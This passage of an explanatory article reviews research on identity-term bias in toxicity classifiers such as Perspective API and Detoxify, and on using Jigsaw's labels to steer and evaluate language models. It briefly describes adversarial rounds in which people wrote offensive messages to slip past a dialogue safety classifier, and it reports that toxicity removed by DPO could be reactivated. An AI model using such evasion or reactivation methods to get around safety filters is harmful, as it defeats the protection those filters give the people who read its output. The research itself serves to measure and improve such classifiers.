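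Borkan and colleagues used the template sentences to compare Perspective's first version with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the balancing method. The last two columns below restate the average equality gap as the share of pairs in which a harmless sentence with the term got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence without it, which would be 50% for an unbiased classifier.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Outscores other harmless sentences, version 1 | Outscores other harmless sentences, version 6 |
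|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 87% | 76% |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 85% | 91% |

More often than not, the first version gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about someone else. This was uncommon by the sixth version, but a harmless sentence containing "gay" still outscored nearly every other harmless sentence, so a strict threshold could still flag it before the others.

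The words "bisexual" and "heterosexual" both raised the toxicity score, although neither was especially common in toxic Wikipedia comments, which complicates the original explanation. The classifier may have generalized from words used in similar sentences, such as "homosexual". If so, counting how often each word appears in toxic comments will not identify every term at risk of bias.

### From templates to real comments

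Templates isolate the effect of a word, but people don't write real comments from templates. Borkan and colleagues therefore had crowd workers mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 comments from Civil Comments, the later dataset from news sites. The workers also caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss.

Tests on real comments found more bias than tests on templates, though largely against the same groups. Balancing helped with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data, but made much less difference across comments of all lengths. Results for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve. Jigsaw's researchers had chosen which terms to add harmless examples for, and had not included terms for those groups.

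Unlike templates, real comments have uncertain labels. Crowd annotators labelled about 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Testing on real comments means treating those labels as correct, even though annotators' judgements can vary with the groups they belong to.

### Swapping terms and names

Another approach is to change only the group mentioned in an existing comment. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a classifier on about 160,000 comments from the Kaggle set. They replaced the identity term in each comment with other identity terms and averaged the absolute change in the classifier's score. On short, harmless comments from a different forum, the average change was 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1.

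They tried three remedies. *Blindness* replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. *Augmentation* adds copies of comments with the identity terms swapped to the training data. *Logit pairing* penalises the classifier during training whenever a comment and its swapped copy get different scores. The table gives scores for one sentence with different endings.

| "Some people are ..." | Baseline | Blindness | Augmentation | Logit pairing |
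|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Blindness treats the groups equally by giving all four harmless sentences a fairly high score. A classifier can therefore pass a test that measures only differences between groups while scoring every group wrongly. Logit pairing works better, and its strongest setting cut the average change in score on harmless comments to 0.002. For terms left out of training, however, the change fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the classifier had mostly learned to ignore the words on the training list.

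Ignoring identity terms can also make a model miss toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, the strongest form of logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that the particular term mattered to the meaning in 27 of the 83. For example, "That's so gay" is a familiar insult but "That's so straight" is not, so giving them equal scores would be a mistake. Garg and colleagues therefore focus on non-toxic comments, where such cases should be rarer.

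Names of individuals can also shift toxicity scores. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They do not identify the model, so this is evidence about toxicity classifiers in general, not the Wikipedia data.

Prabhakaran and colleagues then took 1,000 real comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial people. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. Depending on the threshold, roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. Small shifts in score can change many labels when many comments score near the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that some of these changes may be legitimate, because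 comparing someone to Hitler means something different from comparing them to Gandhi.

### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish *unintended bias*, a property of the model, from *unfairness*, which depends on how people use it. A difference in scores therefore does not by itself show that anyone was harmed. Suppose a model gives high scores to all comments containing "gay". If a website automatically deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss anything that involves the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all the reviewed comments at the same time, the bias may have no effect on the people who wrote them.

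Template and swapping tests can measure how much a word changes a score. Estimating the harm also requires knowing a site's threshold, how often its users write sentences like those tested, and whether a person checks the result.

### Current moderation systems

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and platforms are turning to large language models for moderation. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) compared Perspective with four newer services. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false positive rate on text about the group by the rate on all text, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. For Perspective and Google, which return scores, they compared median scores on harmless text instead. The table gives each service's worst result.

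| Service | Online comments and templates | Longer texts, mainly film and TV summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.58 (LGBT) | 1.22 (men) |
| Google | 1.20 (non-Christian) | 3.58 (non-Christian) |
| OpenAI, flags | 2.19 (non-Christian) | 5.05 (men) |
| Llama Guard | 2.33 (white) | 2.35 (non-Christian) |
| Anthropic | 1.97 (white) | 2.96 (men) |

Perspective performs well, which Proebsting and colleagues attribute to Jigsaw's long attention to the problem. The comparison may overstate its performance, though, because most of the online comments came from Jigsaw's own datasets. The results for films and television are also hard to interpret. Summaries about men may be flagged mainly because they contain more violence, rather than because of the word "man".

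Proebsting and colleagues reran the old template sentences, which avoid that difficulty. Perspective's median score for harmless LGBT sentences was still 3.6 times its median for all harmless sentences, although a ratio of medians does not show whether the scores were high enough to trigger a flag. OpenAI had trained its moderation service on similar templates, and its false positives had nearly disappeared for most groups. But its false-positive rate for LGBT sentences was 3.59 times its overall rate. Because LGBT terms appear in about a fifth of the template sentences, those sentences accounted for roughly 70% of the remaining false flags.

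In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, including replies that opposed hate speech. They also missed hate expressed in coded language. Relying too heavily on particular words would explain both errors.

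More recent evidence is similar but isolates the cause less well. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from the web through several filters, including three language models built for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences with transgender terms and 21.5% of those with cisgender terms. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. These rates include both correct and mistaken flags, and the sentences had already triggered at least one simpler filter. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the moderation models flagged, which suggests that many of the flags were mistakes but does not show how much of the gap between the groups comes from mistakes.

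Language models also differ widely in how readily they flag text of any kind. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from seven benchmarks, one of which includes harmless mentions of social groups. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged about 10%. When a model flags nearly everything, a false alarm on a sentence about a minority is weak evidence of bias against that minority.

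Reclaimed slurs are a harder test than neutral identity terms, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the communities concerned. No system reliably agreed with the labellers, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of the systems date from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer models may do better.

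## Use in toxicity filters, language models and safety classifiers

Perspective API is the best-known product of the Wikipedia labelling project. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service. A website sends it a piece of text and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threat and insult. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

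The public Wikipedia comments made up only part of Perspective's training data. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes the data behind the main toxicity model as a proprietary collection that includes Wikipedia comments and whose full composition was never clear. A second group of models was trained on moderated comments from the New York Times, which shared 16 million of them. Perspective later covered 18 languages and drew on 38 million training records. The roughly 160,000 public toxicity comments would make up about 0.4% of that total. A fault in a recent Perspective score is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the Wikipedia labels.

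Detoxify, an open model that anyone can download, has a clearer link to these datasets, since it was trained on the data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. According to Jigsaw, the task in the third was to build a multilingual model from the data of the first two, so Detoxify draws on both the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. Its scores also reflect Jigsaw's idea of what toxicity is. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

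Chatbot developers also used the Wikipedia comments. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on them to detect offensive messages in conversation. People then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would miss, and the researchers retrained it on the successful ones. This addresses a gap in the Wikipedia data, since most angry editors are not trying to evade a filter.

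### Steering a language model with the labels

Researchers use "detoxification" for two tasks. Model detoxification changes a language model, or how it is sampled, so that it writes less toxic text. Text detoxification rewrites an existing toxic sentence.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, show how Jigsaw's labels can serve the first purpose. They worked with GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. Such a model represents the text so far as vectors, here lists of 1,024 numbers, which each layer updates. Lee and colleagues ran Jigsaw comments through the model, averaged each comment's vectors in the last layer, and trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to separate the toxic comments from the rest. The probe amounts to a direction W in the model's own vector space. While the model was writing, they subtracted a multiple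 of that direction from each vector x:

x′ = x − αW.

A larger α removes more of the toxic direction but damages the text more. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6.

The fall in toxicity is better evidence for the probe than its 94% accuracy, because labeling every comment in the Kaggle set harmless would be right about 90% of the time. It is also unclear which comments the probe was trained on. Lee and colleagues cite the Kaggle set but count 561,808 comments, two and a half times the number with usable labels. Some may come from Civil Comments, or the file may contain duplicates.

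They then compared this edit with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They needed a harmless and a toxic continuation for each prompt. GPT-2 wrote the harmless ones unaided. For the toxic ones they used PPLM, an older steering method that combines a language model with a classifier:

p(y | a) ∝ p(y) × p(a | y).

Here p(y) is the model's probability of a continuation y, and p(a | y) is the classifier's probability that y has the attribute a, in this case toxicity. Suppose the model gives "idea" a probability of 0.10 and "idiot" 0.02, and the classifier gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90. The products are 0.005 and 0.018, so "idiot" goes from one-fifth as likely as "idea" to 3.6 times as likely. PPLM approximates this by slightly adjusting the model's internal values to raise the classifier's score. Reversing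 the attribute makes the text less toxic.

DPO then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]).

The harmless continuation is y₊ and the toxic one is y₋. The probabilities under the original model and the model in training are π₀ and π, respectively. β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the harmless continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one, with both measured against the original model.

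DPO lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed its parameters. The parts of the network that promote toxic words remained but were less active. Lee and colleagues could reactivate them and make the model toxic again, so the training had bypassed the ability without removing it.

That account turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the analysis on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each model, they set the activity of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction to its level after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, this would have reproduced most of it. The table gives toxicity scores.

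| Model | Unchanged | 256 toxic neurons adjusted | Probe subtracted | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and for only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. Subtracting the probe reduced toxicity far more than adjusting the neurons did, but it also raised perplexity in the newer models. Llama's perplexity roughly doubled, as it also did under DPO.

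These experiments use Jigsaw's labels at nearly every stage. The labels define the toxic direction and, through PPLM, shape the pairs used for DPO. Lee and colleagues graded the results with Perspective, and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify. The words closest to the probe's direction are mostly obscenities, which Detoxify also penalises. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one can suppress crude language inside a model, but a model that had learned to produce contemptuous text without swearing might pass the same test.

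### Rewriting toxic comments

Text detoxification has to preserve what the writer meant. "Only an idiot would cite that blog" might become "That blog is not a reliable source". Replacing it with "Thank you for your comment" would be just as civil but would remove the criticism of the blog.

The Jigsaw datasets contain many toxic and many civil comments, but they do not pair toxic comments with civil versions. Jigsaw lists a rewriting model, CAE-T5, that builds on methods for such unpaired data. In one common method, the model turns a toxic comment into a civil one and then back again, and is penalised for any difference between the result and the original. The model could plausibly reconstruct the original from "That blog is not a reliable source", but not from "Thank you for your comment". The model also learns from the toxicity labels what civil and toxic comments look like.

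Checking that a rewrite preserves the comment's meaning matters as much as scoring its toxicity, because a system can always lower the score by deleting content. Some comments also have no civil equivalent, such as a bare threat, which has little left once the threat is removed. Jigsaw says another of its rewriting methods offers alternatives only "when this is possible".

### Filtering what a model reads

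Developers can also filter a language model's training data by scoring each document for toxicity and removing those above a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite papers from Google and DeepMind that describe doing this with Perspective, and a related procedure at the language model company Cohere.

A filter's mistakes harm some groups more than others if its false positive rate differs between them. Suppose it removes 2% of harmless text overall but 8% of harmless text in a particular dialect. A dialect that made up 1% of the harmless text before filtering would make up about 0.94% afterwards. That loss is small and might barely affect a language model trained on the filtered text. If the filter removed 50% of the dialect's harmless text, the share would fall to about 0.5%. The harm therefore depends on the filter's threshold and its error rate at that threshold, and evidence that a classifier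 is biased is not enough to establish either.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering text with Perspective disproportionately removes African-American English and LGBTQ content because Perspective is biased against them. They cite a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, *Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices*, which found that language models performed worse on African-American English and on text that mentions minorities after detoxification. This supports the concern about the finished models, but it doesn't measure what a filter removed from a particular corpus.

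### When the same tool trains and grades

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline to compare other systems against. Another 50 use it to measure online discourse, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 are critiques of the tool.

The figure of 29 is probably too high for filters of language-model training text. The datasets listed under this heading in the survey include AustroTox, a collection of offensive comments in Austrian German, and *Conversations Gone Awry*, a 2018 project on predicting when a discussion will turn hostile. Neither is a corpus for training a general language model. The survey is also a poor measure of how widely researchers use Jigsaw's data, because it excluded 168 papers for not using Perspective, and most of those had used the Kaggle datasets.

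Hartmann and colleagues mainly object that the evaluations are circular. Researchers use Perspective's scores as training labels, test the resulting models on benchmarks that Perspective has labelled, and then use Perspective to score the models' output. A model therefore gets a better score if it avoids a dialect that Perspective wrongly classifies as abusive, and it isn't penalized for producing coded insults that Perspective fails to detect.

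This argument is sound, because a test cannot reveal an error that it shares with the thing tested. But Hartmann and colleagues offer a position paper, with no experiment comparing circular grades with independent human ones, so the size of the error remains unknown from their work. Circularity also varies in degree. It is clearest when researchers grade a model with the tool that labelled its training data. It is weaker in Lee and colleagues' work, which used Perspective to grade a probe trained on Jigsaw comments, because the two classifiers share only some of their training data. By switching to Detoxify, Yang and colleagues stopped relying on a changing commercial service but still relied on Jigsaw's labels.

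### Scores that moved

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without letting users choose a version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. This benchmark contains about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic text, and its published scores dated from before September 2020.

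The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed in the other direction.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. Toxicity results changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when the share of its output classed as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the text itself was the same. The top-ranked models hardly moved, so the ranking was still useful for distinguishing models with very low toxicity from the rest.

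Many researchers kept the old toxicity scores for the prompts and used the newer version of the classifier only to score their models' continuations. The "toxic" prompts therefore included thousands that the newer version scored as harmless, which made the models look safer than they would have in a consistent test. The newer version may well have corrected mistakes, but scores from different years are not comparable.

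The meaning of a single score is also less obvious than it looks. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic. If 0.9 means odds of nine to one in that balanced set, the odds on other material follow from the share of toxic comments there, q:

odds = 9 × q / (1 − q).

In the Kaggle set, where q is 9.6%, this gives odds of 0.96, or a probability of 49%. If only 0.9% of comments were toxic, the probability would be about 8%. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which only half of participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic. That figure is probably close to 49% by coincidence, since the survey had its own mix of comments and its participants disagreed among themselves. But both results are reasons not to read a score of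 0.9 as "nine in ten people would object".

Perspective's errors also vary by language. *Toxic Bias* (2025), by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that moderators relying on its scores would act against four times as many tweets in the original German as in English translation.

### The dispute over the definition

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that the annotators' instructions replaced "and" with "or", so that Perspective was trained on labels that do not match that definition.

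Whether a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, or only one of these, could change which comments count as toxic. A crude joke between friends is rude but may drive nobody away. A courteous argument that some group should lose its rights may drive people away without being rude. These comments are toxic only if meeting one condition is enough.

This criticism does not apply to the Wikipedia toxicity labels. Binns and colleagues reproduce the question shown to annotators, in which a "toxic" comment had to be both uncivil and "somewhat likely to make you leave". The public definition also requires both conditions. The same wording probably applies to the Kaggle set's "toxic" label, if the training file is a cleaned-up version of the Figshare set, as its totals suggest.

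Another set of instructions, quoted by Rieder and Skop, does use "or". It has a four-point scale, where the Wikipedia question had five points. A comment is toxic under these instructions if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". They also ask whether a comment is sexually explicit, a label that Civil Comments has and the Kaggle set lacks, so they probably belong to the later data. Their date is uncertain, however, because Hartmann and colleagues cite them as a document from 2017, the same year that Binns and colleagues published the other version. Jigsaw did not use "or" permanently, since the definition in Goyal and colleagues' 2022 study of raters requires both conditions.

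A separate objection is that toxicity may not drive people away at all. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This fairly challenges the idea that toxicity affects all readers alike, but time spent reading a feed is a poor measure of whether someone would join a discussion. People can keep reading a quarrel while those under attack stop posting, and the Wikimedia survey behind the original project found that many harassed editors took part less.

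### The closure and what can replace Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that it will not help users migrate.

Critics know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw was unusually open. It released data and code, published its finding that early models penalised harmless sentences about gay people, and ran a public competition to reduce such bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this openness and caution that the volume of criticism does not mean Perspective is worse than closed rivals, which nobody can inspect as closely. However, Rieder and Skop found a published model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and performance, only for the English toxicity model.

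Before Perspective shut down, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and released the results. Their archive includes about two million Civil Comments and 159,117 comments from the Wikipedia project. It contains scores and record numbers but no text, so users must match it to the original datasets. Researchers can use it to check how closely a new classifier agrees with Perspective as it stood in mid-2026, but not to score new text or recover the versions used in older papers.

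The open datasets can support a replacement for Perspective on English comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw has released the individual judgements for Civil Comments. A model trained on the label distributions from these judgements or from the Talk Labels would improve on Perspective by giving scores with a plain meaning, which Perspective's lacked. But no one can rebuild Perspective itself from public data, which lack its proprietary comments and most of its material in other languages. The open comments are also around ten years old, and slang and coded insults have changed since.

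Many developers are starting to use language models to judge whether content is harmful. Some of these models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take the definition of harmful content as part of the prompt, so a site can supply its own. The site then doesn't depend on Jigsaw's definition, but its results depend on the exact wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

Pooling several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 94% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if their mistakes are identical. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that in some cases a method that assumes unrelated mistakes keeps making errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than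 chance. Their method estimates which judges tend to agree and adjusts for it. With six language models as judges, it did better than the standard methods on three real tasks, including toxicity. Language models often share training data and design, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.
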